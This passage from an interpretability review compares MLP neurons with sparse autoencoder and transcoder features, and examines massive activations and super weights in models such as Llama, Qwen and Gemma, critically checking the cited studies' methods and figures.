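Arora and colleagues measured how many units a circuit needs in different bases. They used a subject–verb agreement benchmark with four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which a model should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each template, they ranked units by attribution score on 300 sentence pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the top-ranked units, set the rest to their average activation, and measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms on 40 new pairs. A faithful circuit preserves this difference, and removing a complete circuit eliminates it.

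In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output channels, even though each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output channels. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had often used the output channels as the "neurons", which made SAEs look better. Arora and colleagues argue that the neuron activations before the down projection are a fairer baseline because they are in a privileged basis.

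With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features. Switching to RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also remained competitive with SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The factor of 100 is consistent with the symmetry argument, but other differences between output channels and neurons could also contribute to it. For example, the highest attribution scores for output channels came mostly from the last two layers, while those for neurons were spread through the model. Rotating the activations at random and tracing circuits in the rotated basis would be a cleaner test of the argument.

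Neurons in a small circuit may still lack clear meanings, so Arora and colleagues examined what some neurons do. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 neurons with high scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

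These interventions are good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer as described. But the selection was partly manual and left most of the 257 neurons unexplained. The researchers also removed 12 neurons from all their circuits because they were active on every input.

Their addition experiment had a better control. On 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they looked for neurons whose attribution score could identify the last digit of the answer, and found one for each digit with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while values near 0 or 1 both mean good separation. The same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should not matter for decimal addition, gave AUCs between 0.4 and 0.6. The digit neurons are therefore unlikely to come from searching many candidates.

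Existing automatic descriptions, based on ordinary text, mostly did not capture this role. The neuron that best identified sums ending in 1 (AUC 0.999) had a description about the word "and" before lists. The description of another neuron, which identified sums ending in 7, was about years such as 2017. A neuron can evidently have a precise role in one task and a different or broader role elsewhere.

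### Neurons on a benchmark built for autoencoders

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. They treated each neuron's activation as a feature's activation and its down vector as the feature's decoder direction. They also tried a sparse version that keeps only the 10 largest activations on each token.

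Two of the tests, sparse probing and absorption, show both the promise and the difficulty. Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property of the text, such as sentiment, from a few features. Absorption measures how many features share a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", so a lower score is better.

| Features | Probing, Gemma-2-2B | Probing, Llama-3.1-8B | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3.1-8B |
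|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have at most a small advantage over neurons, which they recommend as a baseline for new methods. In their manual evaluation, people found conceptual features about as easily among neurons as among SAE features.

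For both models, a model with random weights (last row of the table) scored higher on probing than the top 10 neurons, and only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the full set of neurons. It also had almost no absorption. These tests are therefore a poor measure of whether a feature corresponds to something the model learned, so similar scores for neurons and SAEs are weak evidence that the two are equally meaningful.

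Sparsifying the neurons also discarded a lot of information. The top 10 explained only 16 percent of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24 percent in the Llama layer's. Part of the loss may occur because Ye and colleagues keep the largest activations and count only positive values as active, even though a gated neuron can subtract its down vector as strongly as it adds it.

### One neuron as two features

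Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this problem by treating each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. The two features write in opposite directions, d and −d. They derive an input direction for each feature so that they can compare it with transcoder features, which each have a single input direction.

When the gate reading is large and positive, the activation is close to the bilinear product (g·x)(u·x), whose gradient is

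(u·x) g + (g·x) u

If the gate and up readings are similar in size and both positive, the gradient points along u + g. If only the up reading is negative, the gradient points along u − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. In the second case, the inputs that drive the neuron point the opposite way, along g − u. For instance, with g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the input (1, −1) opens the gate and makes the up reading negative. The sign doesn't matter if we compare directions by absolute cosine similarity.

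Effective encoders are closely related to the two eigenvectors of a bilinear neuron, which are the sum and difference of g and u after scaling each to length 1. Effective encoders leave out this scaling. Multiplying u by 3 and dividing d by 3 doesn't change what the neuron does, but in the example it moves u + g from (1, 1) to (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.89 with the original direction. The definition therefore works well only if a neuron's gate and up vectors have similar lengths.

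The lengths of the gate vector g and the up vector u also determine whether the two encoders, u + g and u − g, are perpendicular. The encoders' dot product is |u|² − |g|², which is zero when the lengths are equal, whatever the angle between g and u. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead attribute the encoders' being perpendicular to g and u being nearly perpendicular.

In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient direction at high activation roughly matched the predicted encoders. The gate was almost always open at high activations, and positive and negative activations were about equally common. But neither effective encoder applies to the clearest pattern in neuron 31.9634, the "again" neuron, which occurs at moderate activations when both readings are negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they study only the sparse, strong activations and suspect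 that weaker ones may be just as interpretable.

### Neurons inside transcoders

With an input and an output direction for each neuron, they could check whether transcoders had just learned the neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder matches one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder matches the same neuron's down vector, with both cosines above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. They looked for neuron features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows eight of these transcoders. The first two columns of percentages use a threshold of 0.6 at one layer, two thirds of the way up the model. The last column uses 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

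| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

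Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but on average they activate more than ten times as often as other features. They account for over half of all activations in 10 of the 13 transcoders with the looser threshold and in 7 with the stricter one. With the stricter threshold, their share ranges from 14 to 59 percent across the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski state generally that over half of activations in late layers come from neuron features, but this is true of many transcoders, not all.

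Ye and colleagues had reported that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. The two findings are compatible because Ye and colleagues counted each feature in the dictionary equally, regardless of how often it activates.

Because comparing weights alone could be misleading, Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared activations. In a sample of features whose decoders closely matched a neuron's down vector, the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active, with a median AUC of 0.977. But the AUC was below 0.7 for 29 percent of the sample, mostly features whose encoders differed from the neuron's. A matching output direction therefore does not guarantee matching activations. Even good matches can differ in how often they are active; in one Gemma layer, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

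### What recurs when training starts again

If a transcoder's features reflect real structure in the MLP layer, retraining it from different random weights should produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. These were TopK transcoders that kept the 64 strongest features on each token. A feature recurs if the other transcoder has one with similar encoder and decoder directions.

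| Features in dictionary | Neurons matched by a feature | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features | Share of activations from neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 9,800 | 78% | 25% |
| 65,000 | 87% | 13,000 | 74% | 20% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 16,500 | 67% | 16% |
| 256,000 | 93% | 20,400 | 62% | 20% |
| 1 million | 93% | 22,000 | 48% | 13% |

As the dictionary grows, more of the layer's neurons have at least one matching feature, up to 93 percent. This count compares only output directions, so it is more lenient than the definition of a neuron feature. The number of recurring features also levels off. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recur, close to the 20,480 features we get by splitting the layer's 10,240 neurons by sign. This suggests that widening a TopK transcoder adds few reliable features.

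In the last column, neuron features make up at most a quarter of activations in these transcoders, well below their share in the published ones. The difference comes from training, since the published Gemma transcoders use a different method, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.

The result on recurrence also depends on the method. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80 percent of the recurring features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and do not explain the other features. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the MLP layer is too strong for the method used to train most of the published transcoders they examined.

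Some features vary between runs because training hardly changes them. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of non-neuron features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while the encoders of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that ever activated had moved substantially, whether or not they were neuron features.

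When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders from neurons' effective encoders, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron's rose from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. Many different sets of encoders therefore seem to reconstruct the layer about equally well. This weakens the case for treating any particular encoder as meaningful, including one initialized from a neuron.

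### Matching the layer's response to small changes

A good substitute for an MLP layer should respond to small changes in its input the way the layer does. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, and each term is the product of that feature's decoder and encoder directions. We can therefore compute the contribution of neuron features separately.

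For Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. Keeping the same number of the layer's own neurons gave a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder's in late layers. The pattern was similar in all six Gemma 3 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested.

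A feature with nearly the same weights as a neuron will respond as that neuron does, so the high score for neuron features is partly built into their definition. The low score for the other features is more informative, because if they combined several neurons in a way that followed the layer's computation, they should have improved the match. However, the test covers only JumpReLU transcoders and very small changes in the input.

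A case study on arithmetic gives more direct causal evidence but a less clear result. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a published transcoder that write to the same output subspace, 63 of them closely aligned with the neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. In the main text, they credit this drop to neuron features, but in the appendix they report that removing the 63 aligned features alone lowered accuracy only to 75.2 percent. Removing only the other 24, which they describe as artefacts of training, had no noticeable effect. The much larger drop when both groups are removed suggests that the 24 can partly compensate for the loss of the 63.

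### Replacing the layer

Dictionary-learning researchers have long argued that learned features make better substitutes for an MLP layer than neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who introduced a widely used method for tracing circuits through transcoders, found that substituting neurons left more of the variance in the layer's output unexplained than substituting learned features did. It also changed the model's next-token predictions more, as measured by KL divergence.

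Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a high KL divergence and an unexplained share above 1, meaning the output was worse than a constant guess. Gemma 3 normalises the output of its MLP layers, so dropping neurons probably also distorted that output's scale.

They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, KL divergence fell below that of transcoders in every model they tested, though the neurons still explained less of the output's variance. Adding further learned terms improved the explained variance but not the KL divergence. They conclude from this that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

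The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, however. The linear map was trained directly to lower KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce the layer's output. The map is also large, with about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, and each of its output channels can mix all 2,560 channels of the pruned output. A fairer comparison would add the same correction to a transcoder. The experiment does show that the most active neurons retain enough information for accurate predictions, because the map's only input is the pruned output.

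Neurons also did worse than some transcoders in attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. With 10 to 100 active features per token, the published Gemma transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than the same number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

### What dictionaries separate and neurons do not

Shabalin and Piotrowski's clearest result in favour of dictionaries comes from a test on 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they searched the first six layers for the single neuron or transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated that neuron or feature contained the phrase.

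| Model | Features | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | JumpReLU transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |

Classifiers that combined several neurons still detected the phrases well, with an average AUC of at least 0.98 for eight neurons from one Gemma layer. So the neurons' activations contain the information, but no single neuron is devoted to it. The difference between the two Qwen transcoders shows that the training method matters too. Matryoshka training requires small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the layer on their own, and this alone raised the match rate about eightfold.

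The difference between detecting a phrase and representing it also matters when interpreting sparse probing results. On 113 broader classification tasks, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single transcoder feature in every model (0.84 to 0.88 against 0.79 to 0.85). But a neuron can score well on such a test even if its strongest activations are unrelated to the concept.

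Early layers generally seem to rely more on combinations of neurons than later layers do. In the first third of the layers, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs, and their share usually fell further when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most influential nodes. In the last third of the layers, their share was about 40 percent or more for nearly every transcoder.

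Neurons are also harder to interpret below their strongest activations. In one test, a language model saw ten passages that activated one feature and ten that activated another, then had to decide which feature a new passage belonged to. When the passages came from the top of each feature's activation range, the model did about equally well on neurons and transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse on neurons. A description based on a neuron's top examples may therefore be accurate for those examples but wrong for most of the tokens that activate the neuron.

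A learned dictionary, such as a transcoder, can combine several ambiguous neurons into one clear feature. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 become active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' down vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one such feature's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features.

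For dense models, they recommend avoiding transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. They advise against using transcoders at all for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLP networks, because these models have so many neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has about 92,000 neurons per layer, the strongest example for the best neuron in the routed networks contained the target phrase 20.1 percent of the time, almost as often as for the Matryoshka transcoder. A transcoder they trained on a Qwen 3.5 layer had matching features for only about a quarter of the layer's 131,584 neurons.

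## Massive activations and the single weights behind them

In trained models, a few channels of the residual stream hold values thousands of times larger than typical ones on just a few tokens, although the architecture gives no channel a special role. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) first described these values systematically in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Later studies traced them to a handful of neurons in an early MLP layer and, in some models, to a single weight in that layer's down projection.

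### Size and location

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the residual stream at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the five largest magnitudes at one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, while the median was 0.2. They counted at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values.

In this model, massive activations occur in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only on the first token, whereas Mixtral-8x7B also has them on words like "and" and "of". GPT-2 has them too, so they don't require a gated layer.

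The first token's meaning hardly affects whether it develops massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.2-1B was given sequences of five tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, and the first token still developed them.

Massive activations differ from the "outlier features" that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, which are channels with large values on many tokens. Using that definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these channels had massive activations.

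### Rise, plateau and fall

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed the largest activations through the layers of Llama and Qwen models. These activations rise sharply in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the model, and drop abruptly near the end. They call the tokens and channels where these activations occur spike tokens and spike channels.

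The plateau exists because the residual stream is a running sum, so a large value stays until a later layer subtracts it. The middle layers' contributions to the spike channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or more attention or MLP layers add values of similar size and opposite sign. The table counts layers from 1.

| Model | Layers | MLP layers that add the spike | Layers that cancel it |
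|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | MLP 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | MLP 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | attention 40 |

Spike channels also rise together, in nearly fixed ratios, because the MLP layer's weights make them respond to almost the same input direction. The earlier LLaMA2-7B values fit this pattern if the two largest belong to one token and the next two to the other. The ratio between the channels is then 1.69 on the first token and 1.68 on the second.

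Massive activations are closely connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a head's attention regardless of their meaning. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the spike tokens from the third layer onwards, just after the massive activations appear. Normalisation contributes to this concentration by dividing each token's vector by a number that depends mostly on the spikes, so all spike tokens end up with nearly the same vector, whatever the word.

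### Zeroing the activations or fixing them at their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by changing them at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
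|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no damage, so the model depends on the massive activations in particular. The last row shows that replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts changed almost nothing, so they carry very little information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that they work like bias terms, constants that the model adds whatever its input. Zeroing alone could not have shown whether later layers rely on a constant or on a signal that varies with the text.

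### Locating a super weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that create these activations. If a neuron's activation and its down-projection weight for some channel are both exceptionally large, their product dominates the layer's output in that channel. For example, an activation of 200 and a weight of 2 contribute 400, while an activation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.02 contribute 0.002.

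Yu and colleagues find the weight as follows:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the largest value entering and leaving the down projection in every layer.
2. Find a layer where both have a spike. The position of the input spike identifies the neuron, and the position of the output spike identifies the channel.
3. Set the weight that connects them to zero and repeat, until the largest activations have shrunk substantially.

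In Llama-7B, both spikes occur in the third layer, at neuron 7003 and channel 3968. The super weight is therefore the entry for channel 3968 in neuron 7003's down vector. Removing it reduces the massive activation by 75 percent, so other weights must produce the rest.

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six, which belong to two neurons that each write to the same three channels. Within each other listed model that has several super weights, they all write to one channel. The list includes a super weight in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, although Yu and colleagues say that super weights always occur in early layers. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not move its super weights.

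The results agree with earlier activation measurements. The super weight writes to channel 2533 in Llama-2-7B and to channel 4743 in Llama-2-13B, and both are spike channels in Sun, Chen and colleagues' data.

Yu and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs only one prompt. It still requires running the model, since a large weight contributes little if its neuron never has a large activation.

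### Removing the weight and restoring the activation

Yu and colleagues set Llama-7B's super weight to zero and tested the model on seven benchmarks, including LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 next-largest weights by magnitude. In a third test, they removed the super weight but restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears.

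| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | C4 perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 763.7 | 1,211.1 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 476.2 | 720.6 |

Yu and colleagues describe the accuracy without the super weight as guessing. This is roughly right, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, is 39.6 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among four answers.

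Removing the super weight shifts the model's output probability towards stopwords and punctuation. Averaged over 500 LAMBADA prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubles, while a full stop becomes five times as likely and a comma ten times. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, whereas the model without the super weight has "the" as its top prediction, at 9.0 percent.

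Yu and colleagues calculate that restoring the activation recovers about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, but that figure may be too high. On two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's reported accuracy equals the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31 percent. Restoring the activation reverses only about a tenth of the increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on both C4 and WikiText-2.

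The super weight affects the model partly through the massive activation, but most of the damage from removing the weight remains after that activation is restored. One possible reason is that the weight acts on every token, adding a smaller amount to the same channel wherever its neuron is active. Another is that the experiment may have missed some massive activations, since Yu and colleagues refer to only one and LLaMA2-7B can have four.

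The collapse shows that the intact model depends on this weight, but not that the weight stores the knowledge the benchmarks test. All later layers read from the residual stream and were trained with the spike present. Removing the spike gives them inputs unlike those in training, which could disrupt many abilities at once even if other weights hold the knowledge.

A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that weights important to a model are not necessarily useful to train. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest as super weights in OLMo-1B. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65 percent to about 25 percent. Training 4,096 random positions in the down projections instead raised it to 64.18 percent, although they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues list two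 super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the trained weights were probably large but not super weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning large weights in isolation than about super weights.

### Massive weights are whole neurons

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) looked one step earlier, at the neuron activations that enter the down projection. They used the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place at the start of a text, because it reliably triggers massive activations in most of them. In Mistral-7B, the first full stop normally carries the massive activations, but if the text begins with the BOS token, that token carries them instead.

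They run the model on this marker, find the layer where the massive activations originate, and rank its neurons by activation size. The "top-k massive weights" are the rows of the gate and up projections for the k highest-ranked neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the top five neurons have 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 such weights, about 0.0005 percent of the model.

A neuron whose gate and up vectors are zero is never active, so "top-5 zeroing" is the same as removing five neurons. "Top-5 retaining" removes all the others in the layer, which in Llama-3-8B leaves five out of 14,336. Perplexities in the table are averages over three text collections, and accuracies are averages over five benchmarks.

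| Model | Measure | Intact | Five neurons removed | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 8.22 | 122.74 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Perplexity | 5.43 | 7,707 | 6.89 |
| Llama-3-70B | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Perplexity | 3.61 | 1,135 | 5.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

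For Llama-3-8B's accuracy on these benchmarks, the five neurons matter much more than the rest of their layer, but both tests leave the other 31 layers intact. The remaining neurons in the layer are still useful, since removing them more than doubles perplexity. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Oh, Shin and Oh draw, that pretraining concentrates learning on the massive weights.

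Several neurons can also share a role, in which case removing them one at a time understates their importance. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking any one, two or three of four critical neurons did only mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

### Evidence from other model families

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment with Yu and colleagues' coordinates, and perplexity rose sharply in all five models they tested. It rose from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They zeroed a single weight in Mistral-7B and two to six at once in the other models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose by a factor of more than 4,000, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Evidently, a model can still often pick the right answer by comparing the probabilities of a few fixed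 options, even after damage that ruins its prediction of ordinary text.

They also checked whether a super weight's position depends on the prompt. Across 1,000 passages, the same nine positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes every time, while the next most consistent position did so in only 63 percent. This supports locating super weights from one forward pass, although a consistent spike alone does not prove that its weight is indispensable.

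For five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-9B and three newer Llama models, Subramanian and colleagues instead removed the two largest weights in the down projections. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed, which they take as evidence that super weights are not universal. But they did not search these models for activation spikes, and such a search might have found an important weight in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five, which does have massive activations. The result does show that magnitude alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance. Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weights, at about 1.20, exceed OLMo-1B's, at 0.83, yet removing them had little effect.

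*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations on every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. This appears to conflict with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' finding that spikes in Qwen models affect only a few tokens. The studies may be describing different things, because a channel that is large on every token is more like an outlier feature than a spike confined to the first token.

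Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed these activations in Pythia 160M, which has no gated layers, but not in Qwen or Gemma. Zeroing the six largest cut next-token accuracy from 41.2 to 21.1 percent, while zeroing six random ones cut it only to 40.6 percent. They did not replace the six largest with their averages, so the test doesn't show whether these activations act as constants, as they do in LLaMA2.

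Mixture-of-experts models can depend on similarly small parts. In Mixtral-8x7B, Oh, Shin and Oh found that the layer with massive weights sends the start marker almost entirely to one expert. Removing 50 of that expert's neurons reduced accuracy considerably but did not destroy the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pruning just a few experts significantly lowers output quality, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

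Gemma-2 models are the clearest exception. Oh, Shin and Oh set the entire gate and up projections of the chosen layer to zero without noticeably reducing accuracy, and they found no attention sinks. They suggest that Gemma-2's activations differ because it normalises the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. A capable gated model therefore need not depend on a few neurons in one early layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide more direct evidence from training experiments, in which they suppressed massive activations without making the models worse at predicting text.

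## How the weights of one MLP layer produce massive activations

Deleting a single weight from an early MLP layer can remove most of a massive activation, but this doesn't explain how the layer turns a normalised vector into values in the hundreds or thousands. Two studies from 2026 look for the explanation in the layer's weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the layer as bilinear and find that it strongly amplifies one direction of its input. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues argue that the bilinear approximation fails in most models, and trace the massive activation to a single input channel instead.

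### One direction, squared

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a layer that adds the spike a step-up block and one that cancels it a step-down block. In Llama 2 7B, these are the MLPs of layers 2 and 31. They compared the full vector of gate readings in these blocks before and after SiLU on 1,024 sentences of web text. SiLU hardly changed the vector's direction or length for spike tokens, so they replaced SiLU(z) with z. With this replacement, the layer's output in channel k is x'Q_k x, where Q_k is the interaction matrix for that channel.

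The size of this quadratic form was measured for every output channel of every MLP layer. In Llama 2 7B, the spike channels had far larger values than the rest, but only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, the channels with unusually large values were 788, 1384 and 4062, which are that model's spike channels. The places where spikes can occur can therefore be identified from the weights, without running the model on any text.

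In Llama 2 7B, each spike channel's matrix also has one eigenvalue that is orders of magnitude larger than the others, which other channels' matrices lack. If λ_k is this eigenvalue and s its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, the output in channel k is approximately λ_k (s·x)². Once we fold the RMSNorm gains into the weights, x always has length √n, where n is the width of the stream. If θ is the angle between s and x, then s·x = √n cos θ, and the output is

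λ_k n cos²θ

Sun, Canziani and colleagues print λ_k √n cos θ, which omits the square. With n = 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, the difference is large:

| Cosine between x and s | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | λ_k | λ_k |
| 0.1 | 6.4 λ_k | 41 λ_k |
| 0.5 | 32 λ_k | 1,024 λ_k |
| 1 | 64 λ_k | 4,096 λ_k |

A cosine of 1/64 is typical for a random direction at this width. The corrected formula gives a perfectly aligned token an output 4,096 times as large as a token with that cosine, while the printed formula gives it one only 64 times as large. Squaring the cosine makes it easier to see how the same weights can produce values in the thousands on one token and almost zero on the next.

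### Why the spike channels rise together

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that all spike channels share nearly the same leading eigenvector, which explains why they rise together and in fixed ratios. They may share it because one neuron supplies nearly all of Q_k in every spike channel. Each Q_k would then be that neuron's symmetric matrix multiplied by its down weight for channel k. All these matrices would have the same eigenvectors, and the ratio between two spike channels would be the ratio of the neuron's two down weights.

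A single neuron usually has two nonzero eigenvalues, so one dominates only if the gate and up vectors are nearly parallel or opposite. If their cosine is c, the smaller eigenvalue is (1 − |c|)/(1 + |c|) times the size of the larger. This ratio is a third when c is 0.5 and about 5 percent when c is 0.9. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the neurons with exceptionally large down weights in spike channels have highly collinear gate and up vectors. Such neurons are unusual, since Gerstner and Schütze found that most gate–up cosines are close to zero.

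Neuron 7890 in Llama 2 7B appears to be one of them. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) places the model's super weight, which writes to spike channel 2533, in this neuron's down vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a "super neuron" with the same index, whose gate and up vectors are exceptionally long. The gate vector's length is more informative because the up vector's scale is arbitrary. The neuron's down vector is close to zero in most channels and large in a few. When the input has a high cosine similarity with the gate vector, the gate opens and the up reading is very large.

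### One input channel

Mao and colleagues ask what happens when one entry of the input becomes very large. Let channel j of x have the value t, and keep the other channels fixed. Neuron i's gate reading is then t g_ij plus a constant, and its up reading is t u_ij plus another constant. As t grows, SiLU of the gate reading divided by t approaches g_ij if g_ij is positive and zero if it is negative. The up reading divided by t approaches u_ij. The layer's output therefore approaches

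t² Σ_i g_ij u_ij d_i, summed over neurons with g_ij > 0

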